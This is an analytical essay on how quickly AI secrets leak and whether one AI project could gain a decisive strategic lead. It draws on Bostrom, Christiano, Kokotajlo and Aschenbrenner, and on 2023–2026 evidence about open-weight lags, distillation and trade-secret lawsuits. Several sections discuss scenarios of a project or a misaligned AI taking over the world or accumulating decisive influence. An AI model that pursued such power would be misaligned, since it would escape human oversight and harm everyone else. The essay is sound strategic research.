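An AI model is software, so a rival who steals one could in principle run it the same day. But AI might improve so fast that even a lead of a few months would matter a great deal. From 2014, a small group of researchers argued about whether one developer could get far ahead of all the others, and part of their argument depended on how quickly secrets leak.

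### Bostrom's comparison with past races

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to allow world domination. The answer depends partly on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one, and partly on how long AI takes to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, a period Bostrom called the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

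To see how wide such gaps tend to be, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

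He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. All six gaps are catch-up lags, and none falls between four months and three years. In the three short races, both countries had been developing rockets for years, so those gaps probably reflect how evenly matched the two sides were rather than how fast secrets leaked.

A gap of a few months could still decide the outcome if progress accelerates. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A rival that starts six months later reaches the self-improvement stage in month 15, three months after the leader has reached strong superintelligence.

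Bostrom expected imitation to narrow such gaps, but thought it might stop working if the leader got far enough ahead. He compared the follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. The leader's newest ideas might be useless on the follower's older systems. A project run by an AI would also have no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe. Even a rival that could watch the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better approach.

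Readers questioned that last point in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the chapter by Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book. One asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach would lose, and that the code might not suit its computers. Both could be right, because a rival can watch a project without having a copy of its code.

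### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote a dissenting section for Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. A small group with a technological advantage will normally research more slowly than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. Usually the small group does not try to prevent this, since it can earn more by selling or leasing its technology.

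Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. World output was then roughly $80 trillion a year, so even that improvement would bring the team only to about an eighth of it:

$1 billion × 10,000 = $10 trillion

Christiano added in the comments that a 1,000-fold improvement would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader objected that a project would not need to outproduce everyone if it could steal what others made or control a few crucial parts of the economy. Christiano thought theft was more likely to work against the project, because governments could seize a very profitable firm's assets. But he accepted that a sudden jump in AI ability could give one project a decisive lead, especially if the jump surprised the world.

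In 2019 Christiano described a more general reason to expect power to stay spread out, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, if an AI has goals its makers did not intend, a group of humans with similar resources could match whatever it does to gain long-term influence. Humans who start with 99 percent of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence.

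Secrecy is a problem for this assumption because a group cannot copy a method it does not know about. The problem would be less serious if the method leaked quickly, since the group could adopt it soon after the AI did. But the delay could still be fatal if the method worked quickly enough, so the assumption depends on methods leaking fast relative to how soon they give the AI an advantage.

### Kokotajlo's case for a secret lead

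Christiano had suggested that advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who studied how AI might develop, accepted this picture but argued that a single project might still be able to take over the world. He put the chance at at least 30 percent.

His argument began with warships and aircraft. Since the Industrial Revolution, he claimed, the strongest country had several times been powerful enough to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, the lead that allows this should shrink in proportion:

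30 years ÷ 10 = 3 years, or 30 years ÷ 100 = 0.3 years

Kokotajlo considered leads of this length fairly common among technology projects. He thought an AI project could keep one for a few years, because leaks would not speed up as much as research. Spies would still need years to work their way up inside an organisation, and companies would still use much the same internet. New AI tools might help either the spies or the people trying to stop them. He said he was not very confident about this.

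He also had to explain why no country gained such a lead during the Industrial Revolution. He suggested that Britain's bans on exporting machines failed because secrets leak far more from an entire economy than from one AI project. The British record only partly supports this. Arkwright's spinning frame still took about 20 years to reach the United States, although the bans probably caused little of that delay.

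In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he compares six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own figures give less:

0.5 years × 10 = 5 years, or 0.5 years × 100 = 50 years

A six-month lead is therefore worth 30 years of progress at the old pace only if progress becomes at least 60 times faster, and a 60-fold speedup is in the upper half of his range.

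He also cites the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb, as evidence that secrets can last. But the design had leaked by 1945, and the four years are how long the Soviet Union took to catch up. The case therefore suggests that AI leads will last if AI is slow to build, not that AI secrets would leak slowly.

One commenter doubted that Germany could have conquered the world of 1910, because Europe then could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to sustain a modern army. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The objection also applies to AI, since a project far ahead of its rivals might still depend on others for chips and electricity.

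### The argument in the comments

In his reply to the post, Christiano argued that the main obstacle to a secret lead was the incentive to sell. A firm that lets others use its inventions earns money to spend on computers and research, so a firm that hoards them falls behind. He also argued that if a firm's inventions made it much more productive than everyone else, it could grow to dominate the world simply by selling products.

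He also thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few clever people talking to each other, in which case keeping ideas secret would not be enough to stay ahead. A project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like an alliance of states than a company. He agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He mainly disagreed about whether a company could pull ahead in this way.

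Kokotajlo answered that AI companies could survive for years without selling much. DeepMind was losing its owner, Google, around $1 billion a year. But another commenter pointed out that backers might be unable to keep funding a hoarding project if the rest of the economy was growing extremely fast. An investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. Kokotajlo took this seriously and suggested that a government could fund a secret project instead, because its tax revenue would grow with the economy.

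Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that a company could make money from a secret technology by selling its use while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This considerably weakens Christiano's objection, because a company that runs software on its own computers has much less need to choose between selling the technology and keeping it secret. Similarly, managers in the Yale survey thought processes were easier to keep secret than products.

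The commenters also discussed how long a rival would take to use a leak. One noted that 30 years was plenty of time to understand and copy stolen technology during the Industrial Revolution, but in a much faster future a rival might have three years or a few months. Even with the leader's source code, the rival might not learn to use it well before it was out of date. Another replied that understanding stolen code would probably speed up along with everything else. If the first commenter is right, leaks matter less as research speeds up, even if spies steal secrets as quickly as ever.

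### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

None of these critics found the mistake that later changed Kokotajlo's mind. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and by the time the follower needs to collect as many ideas as the leader has now. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secret ideas as before.

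He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If one car sets off three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. In practice, projects also use published research. He then supposed that the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public sources. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

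The difference is easier to see with numbers, which here are only an illustration. Suppose the leader makes p private discoveries a year, each of which leaks to the follower after L years. The follower gains r ideas a year in total, counting both leaks and published research. At any moment the leader's hoard consists of the discoveries it has made in the last L years:

hoard = p × L

clock lead = (p × L) ÷ r

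If the leader makes 20 private discoveries a year, each of which leaks after one year, and another 20 discoveries a year are public, the follower gains 40 ideas a year. The leader's hoard is 20 ideas, so its clock lead is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 years. The table shows the effect of speeding up different parts of this example tenfold.

| What speeds up tenfold | Private ideas a year (p) | Public ideas a year | Leak lag (L) | Hoard | Follower gains a year (r) | Clock lead |
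|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 1 year | 20 | 40 | 6 months |
| All research, but not leaks | 200 | 200 | 1 year | 200 | 400 | 6 months |
| All research and leaks | 200 | 200 | 0.1 years | 20 | 400 | 18 days |
| Only the leader's research | 200 | 20 | 1 year | 200 | 220 | 11 months |
| Only public research | 20 | 200 | 1 year | 20 | 220 | 1 month |

If all research speeds up but leaks do not, the leader has ten times as many secret ideas but is still only six months ahead. If leaks speed up too, the lead falls to 18 days.

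The leader gains little time when it alone speeds up. The follower would need five years to match the leader's unleaked ideas at its old rate of 40 ideas a year, but it soon gains 220 a year because the leader's faster discoveries also leak. In this example, the leader's lead can never be longer than the time its ideas take to leak, because the follower will have everything the leader knows today after that time. To get further ahead, the leader must stop the leaks or know things that the follower cannot use.

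The last row shows the problem Kokotajlo had overlooked. When most progress is public, faster progress helps the follower make up for the leader's few secrets sooner. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of faster progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

The calculation also shows how much of the research the leader would need to do. As long as the follower gets everything that the leader publishes or leaks, the clock lead equals the private share of all new ideas multiplied by the leak lag. With a leak lag of one year, a leader that makes 10 percent of discoveries is about five weeks ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. That share gives:

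0.30 × 1 year = 0.3 years, or just under four months

By his own estimate, a lead that short is enough only if progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

His correction does not settle the question, because nobody knows whether domination requires a lead in time or in ideas. A commenter on the review asked whether the number of ideas was what counted, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If it is, his original argument partly holds in the second row of the table, where six months' worth of secrets contains 200 ideas instead of 20. One of those might lead to a weapon that the follower cannot resist. The argument then depends on leaks staying slow while research speeds up. Kokotajlo still expected that to happen to some extent, but was unsure whether it would make up for the effect he had missed.

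The example leaves out the time a rival needs to put a leaked idea to use. If this takes another six months, L is effectively 18 months, and the six-month lead in the first row becomes nine months. Independent rediscovery would shorten the lead.

### Time for safety

A lead could also help a developer with no wish to dominate anyone. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers an AI that is finished except for its control methods, which need another six months of work. A developer with a year's lead could pause to do that work, but one with only a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it paused. Safety measures might also make an AI slower, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept.

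Bostrom therefore worried that publishing algorithms and source code would make the race too close. But he also thought a close race would make a small group less likely to keep the gains from AI for itself. Secrecy gives a careful developer time for safety work, but it would also help a less scrupulous one take power.

Ord drew a gloomier conclusion from the atomic spies, arguing that even if an AI group matched the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak as fast as the atomic secrets had, within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. He concluded that developers should work on safety all along rather than plan to add it just before they finish building powerful AI. He expected secrets to be even harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. He also suggested that a belief in open technology might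 motivate leakers as communism had motivated the atomic spies.

However, Ord treats the time secrets take to leak, two months to two years, as nearly all of the leader's advantage. The Soviet Union was four years behind with the bomb despite those leaks. A rival AI developer would also need enough computers, data and skilled engineers to use what it learned. Ord's inference would be sound if the rival already had these, but otherwise the leader might stay ahead for much longer.

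The leak lags alone may leave more time than he suggests. The upper end of Ord's range is four times as long as Bostrom's six months of safety work. A rival may also need several secrets to build a competitive system, in which case the slowest leak matters most. Postponing safety research would still be unwise, because a developer cannot know in advance which secrets will last.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

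In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American companies should adopt far stricter security to protect their lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He forecast that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese government. He thought this could still be prevented, but would soon be irreversible.

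Aschenbrenner distinguished two things that a spy could steal. One is a model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up a finished AI model. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. He was not very worried about the weights of 2024 models, which would soon be out of date. But he feared that China might one day steal a model able to do AI research by itself, use it to speed up its own work, and wipe out the American lead.

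He considered it more urgent to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. He thought researchers were already finding the ones that would lead to AGI. Developers had published most such techniques until a few years earlier, which helped competitors keep up, but the leading laboratories had since stopped. If those laboratories could also prevent leaks, he expected their secrets to give them an advantage equal to having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

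That estimate assumes that secrets last a long time. Aschenbrenner put the trend in algorithms at half an order of magnitude a year, which means that the same computing power achieves about three times as much each year. At that rate, an advantage of 10 to 100 times takes two to four years to build up:

10^(0.5 × 2) = 10, and 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100

Two years is the longest leak lag in Ord's range. A two-month lag would be equivalent to having only about 1.2 times the computing power. Aschenbrenner also counted some improvements that this trend leaves out, so a 10-fold advantage might take somewhat less time by his count. His higher figure still requires secrecy well beyond what Los Alamos achieved for most of its important ideas.

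His evidence that companies can keep such secrets came from trading firms that use mathematical models. People had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms stayed ahead. The comparison is useful because many AI techniques are just as easy to explain. But it rests on what insiders told him about firms that were still successful, and firms that had lost their secrets would be less likely to come up. He also acknowledged that a determined intelligence service is a much more dangerous opponent than a rival trader.

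According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the AI laboratories had access to important secrets, and the companies hardly checked their backgrounds. He thought only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough, so companies could vet and monitor those people and keep the details from everyone else. To protect against a full effort by the Chinese state to steal secrets, he wanted the government to help with data centres cut off from outside networks, security clearances, and secure rooms for all research staff.

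AI companies worried that such measures would slow them down. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would be better off keeping the results of research at 90 percent of full speed than losing everything at full speed. The earlier example supports him if security works even slightly. A 10 percent slowdown cuts the leader's private discoveries from 20 to 18 a year, so the follower gains 38 ideas a year instead of 40. To keep its six-month lead, the leader needs a leak lag of:

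0.5 × 38 ÷ 18 = 1.06 years

For the United States as a whole, security that delayed leaks by about three weeks would therefore make up for the slowdown it caused. But a single company that slowed down might lose to other American companies, which is why Aschenbrenner did not expect companies to adopt such security voluntarily.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China had already penetrated all the American laboratories and was downloading their research every night. That would mean a leak lag of about a day. Yet Aschenbrenner believed that American algorithms were well ahead of Chinese ones. Both claims could be true only if Chinese developers needed a long time to use what they stole, and in that case better security would help less than he hoped.

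Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner wanted a lead to allow time for safety research. A lead of one or two years would leave room for, say, an extra six months of it, while one or two months would leave none. He and Ord agreed that AI laboratories would leak under ordinary security, but they disagreed about how much security could improve. Aschenbrenner could cite one wartime success, in which Fermi's measurements of graphite were kept unpublished and so did not alert the Germans to their own mistake about the material. Ord could reply that the bomb design later leaked from the same project.

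They also differed in how much they depended on people heeding a warning in time. Ord's advice to begin safety research early works even if every secret leaks. Aschenbrenner's plan required years of preparation, and a security expert he consulted thought that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The two-year period in his forecast ended in June 2026.

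## How fast AI know-how has reached rivals, 2023 to 2026

By December 2026 the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best one on sale. Rivals took years to match bombs, stealth fighters and memory chips. The three-month gap does not measure how fast AI secrets leak, because companies can also catch up by using techniques their rivals publish, studying models their rivals sell access to, or reaching the same ideas on their own. There is less evidence on leaks themselves: one well-informed guess, a few secrets with known dates, and some court cases.

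### What insiders know first

In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders asked how far ahead of outsiders the staff of AI companies are. Buck, who drafted the post, guessed that the private information he would get from a job at a leading AI company would be as useful as a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. Company staff he asked tended to give similar figures, but he did not survey them properly.

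This is close to the shortest of the atomic leaks that Ord listed, but it isn't quite a leak lag. Buck weighed information by how much it would help him make AI safer, and a competitor would care much more about training recipes than he does. Company researchers also talk to him, and a few have volunteered what sounded like important secrets, so an outsider without such contacts would be further behind. On the other hand, a job gives access to only some of one company's secrets.

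Some individual secrets have lasted longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023, and it kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months. Its staff also learned early that more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains. Knowing this could save rivals an expensive experiment, and they could not learn it by studying a finished product.

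Other secrets were known at more than one company. In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. People at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already knew them, but Buck and Anders do not explain how. The companies could have heard rumours, hired someone who knew, or run the experiments themselves, so the case may not involve a leak.

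Buck thinks there are fewer such secrets now, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish them. Even when Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. He also knows of little information that several leading companies had before the public did. If he is right, AI secrets mostly stay inside one company until they become public. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its reasoning method.

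### The first copies of a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. OpenAI had an early version, which news reports called Q*, by November 2023.

| Date | Event | Months since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2023 | OpenAI has an early version | 0 |
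| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of its first reasoning model, o1 | 10 |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, puts a preview of its own reasoning model online | 12 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights and training method of R1 | 14 |

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the best closed models at its release, which is exactly how long OpenAI's preview had been out. But a catch-up lag starts with the leader's first working version. If the November 2023 version already worked, the lag was about 14 months, and OpenAI kept its work secret for ten of them.

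DeepSeek showed a reasoning model of its own about ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 appeared. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, suggests why. It gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, but it could not sell the model without revealing that the approach worked. The Soviet bomb project likewise expanded after Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was possible.

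In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek also published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. This makes independent work a more likely explanation than theft, though DeepSeek may well have picked up rumours too. Newspapers had reported that Q* existed, and that alone could have encouraged a rival to pursue similar research.

### How far behind open-weight models are

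Most estimates of how far rivals lag behind the leading AI companies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Raschka compared each important open-weight model with the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

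These figures depend on the date of measurement, because the gap shrinks with each strong open-weight release and grows again until the next. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out.

The method also tends to make lags look short. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 71 days behind. That is the time between the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama's release, so his method counts Llama as having caught up with GPT-4o. But the research firm SemiAnalysis gave Llama 86 points on a combination of four tests and GPT-4o 95.5. It found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's launch. Raschka's method can give a shorter lag because it counts an open model as having caught up with GPT-4o if it beats GPT-4o's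 predecessors, even if it falls well short of GPT-4o itself.

Other researchers mostly find somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrived at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take over them. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

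2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also found that the length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but neither trend has a long record.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two older Chinese models and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

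The measured gap between open and closed models depends almost as much on the choice of test as on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and developers of open models may have done so more. If so, the secret tests give a better estimate of the gap.

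| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese model, December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American model, December 2026 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
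| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 |

All these estimates are rough. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, but the plausible range for a single model, Kimi K2.6, spanned 11 points, from 148 to 159. Much of that uncertainty probably affects all recent models alike, so the gap is more certain than any one model's score. Even so, an estimate of four months could easily be off by a month or two.

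### What the gap leaves out

A rival can get within a few months of the leader without any leaked secrets. It can use published research, make its own discoveries, spend more on computing power, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Leaks may also contribute, but test scores do not measure how much, so a gap of a few months does not mean that secrets leak in a few months.

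Epoch AI's estimates of computing power show how hard these causes are to separate. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵, some 11 times as many, to train GPT-5, released almost six months earlier. The two models scored nearly the same, 148 and 150.

Better algorithms account for some of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, which makes about 1.7-fold in six months:

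11 ÷ 1.7 = 6.5

That leaves a factor of more than six to explain. Distillation, Moonshot's own unusually good techniques, and techniques from American companies could all have contributed. So could a mistake in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative. Buck and Anders think distillation probably contributed substantially to open-weight models in general. If so, the developers of those models are further behind in algorithms than the models' scores suggest.

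Some Chinese developers keep their models closed, so the best downloadable model may not be China's best. So far this seems to make little difference. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, while Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored 152.

A bigger problem is that public comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If a company held such a model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, a rival that appeared to be three months behind would actually be ten months behind.

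### Researchers who change companies

AI researchers change employers often, and California's ban on non-compete clauses makes this easier. In August 2026, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios) described the industry as one closely connected ecosystem. Google had just lost two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, had lost four co-founders within a year. AI companies also invest in each other and rent computers from the same providers.

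Information also leaks without anyone resigning. Buck says that he often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that some companies keep close track of such rumours.

Most of the moves Axios describes were between American companies. They probably help those companies keep up with each other more than they help Chinese ones, much as Silicon Valley's electronics firms lost know-how to their neighbours while pulling ahead of those on Route 128. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese laboratory could offer $100 million to someone with all the secrets in their head to move. There is little public evidence of this happening on any scale.

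### What the courts have found

Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that engineers who left for OpenAI had taken source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026. xAI's next complaint focused on a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know how xAI had trained its Grok 4 model.

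In June 2026 Lin dismissed this version too, and did not allow xAI to try again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a ruling for xAI could expose any of them to a lawsuit. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

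The ruling leaves open whether any secrets changed hands. *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lin held that the complaint at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which the federal trade secrets law does not forbid. A company could therefore learn something valuable in a job interview without breaking that law, as long as it did not prompt the candidate to reveal secrets. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs.

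Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI has gone further but has less to do with AI. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used former Apple employees to get confidential information about products, manufacturing and suppliers for its own consumer devices. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to stop people from leaving.

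At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an order barring the use of Apple's secrets, but he had not yet ruled, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Hours before the hearing, OpenAI alleged that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence for this. OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026).

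A criminal case provides firmer evidence of theft. In early 2024 the American government arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, and accused him of stealing AI technology for use in China. Situational Awareness said there were probably many more such thefts. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files mostly described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not how to train a particular model. Ding had copied them in 2022 and 2023, so the public learned of the theft one to two years after it happened. The jury did not have to decide whether the theft helped any Chinese company catch up, and nobody has published an estimate of any time it saved.

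### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can use distillation to learn from a rival's model without a spy or a former employee. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include worked solutions, the new model can pick up some of the rival model's problem-solving methods. The developer does not learn how the rival trained its model, and still needs a decent model of its own to start from.

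American companies forbid customers to distill their models, and they say Chinese competitors have done it anyway. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic base these accusations on their own records, and both compete with the firms they accuse. DeepSeek's researchers have denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though they acknowledged that their web data contained some text those models had written.

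Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, distillation can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. Collecting enough answers, training on them and testing the result then takes weeks or months.

Ordinary secrecy cannot stop distillation, because the rival learns from the product itself. A company can limit what its model shows users, as OpenAI did by hiding o1's full reasoning, or look for suspicious accounts. Its only other option is to delay the release and lose sales, which a company far enough ahead might accept. Buck and Anders expect leading companies to become more secretive if AI begins to speed up their own research, because those companies would then feel less pressure to release each model.

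### Aschenbrenner's forecast two years later

Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government by June 2026. Public evidence does not yet show whether they did. Ding copied his files before the forecast, so his case does not confirm it. A theft of training methods might stay hidden for years, as some of the atomic thefts did.

Another of his expectations is easier to check. He thought American laboratories would be years ahead if they could protect their secrets, and that the gap between closed and open models would widen considerably. Public comparisons instead show gaps of three to ten months. At a threefold improvement each year, a four-month lead in algorithms is worth about 1.4 times the computing power:

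3^(4 ÷ 12) = 1.44

He had hoped for an advantage of 10 to 100 times.

By his own reasoning, the small gap would suggest that the secrets leaked, but Chinese developers may have needed them less than he thought. He expected them to get stuck for lack of training data without the next breakthrough, which he thought would involve reinforcement learning and hoped to keep from them. OpenAI already had an early reasoning model when he wrote this. DeepSeek matched it after OpenAI had put it on sale, then published a method anyone could use. That looks more like rapid imitation than successful espionage. Buck and Anders likewise doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce".

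Aschenbrenner could still be partly right. If American companies' strongest internal models are as far ahead as Axios reported, their lead may be considerably larger than public scores suggest. At least part of it would then come from keeping finished models private, whereas he expected it to come mainly from secret algorithms.

### Weaknesses that two companies found separately

In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, and both companies are withholding their methods. They told the American government first and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

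The two companies gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies were also not fully independent, because they hire from the same small group of researchers and build similar models. Even so, the episode suggests that discoveries by AI may not stay exclusive for long. Academics took nearly seven years to rediscover GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography, at a time when few people worked on the subject. Anyone who has a capable model can use it for such work, so how long a discovery stays exclusive could depend on how soon rivals get a model as good as the one that made it.

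Suppose, purely for illustration, that the companies' internal models are three months ahead of the ones they sell, and that open-weight models are another six months behind, as Barry found in cybersecurity. Anyone could then download a model of similar ability in nine months:

3 + 6 = 9

A model with similar test scores might still not find the same weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have used a great deal of computing power or expert help to find them. But other researchers now have a reason to look, because they know there are weaknesses to find.

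Both companies have brought forward their move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. They apparently do not want to depend on the secret for much longer than that. News about cryptography that month also led Raschka to calculate how far behind open-weight models were.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

Algorithmic insights are harder to confine than model weights. A company can keep weights on a few secure servers and forbid anyone to copy them to a laptop, but many people need to know a technique in order to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and its inventors' heads, so a thief can try whichever is easiest.

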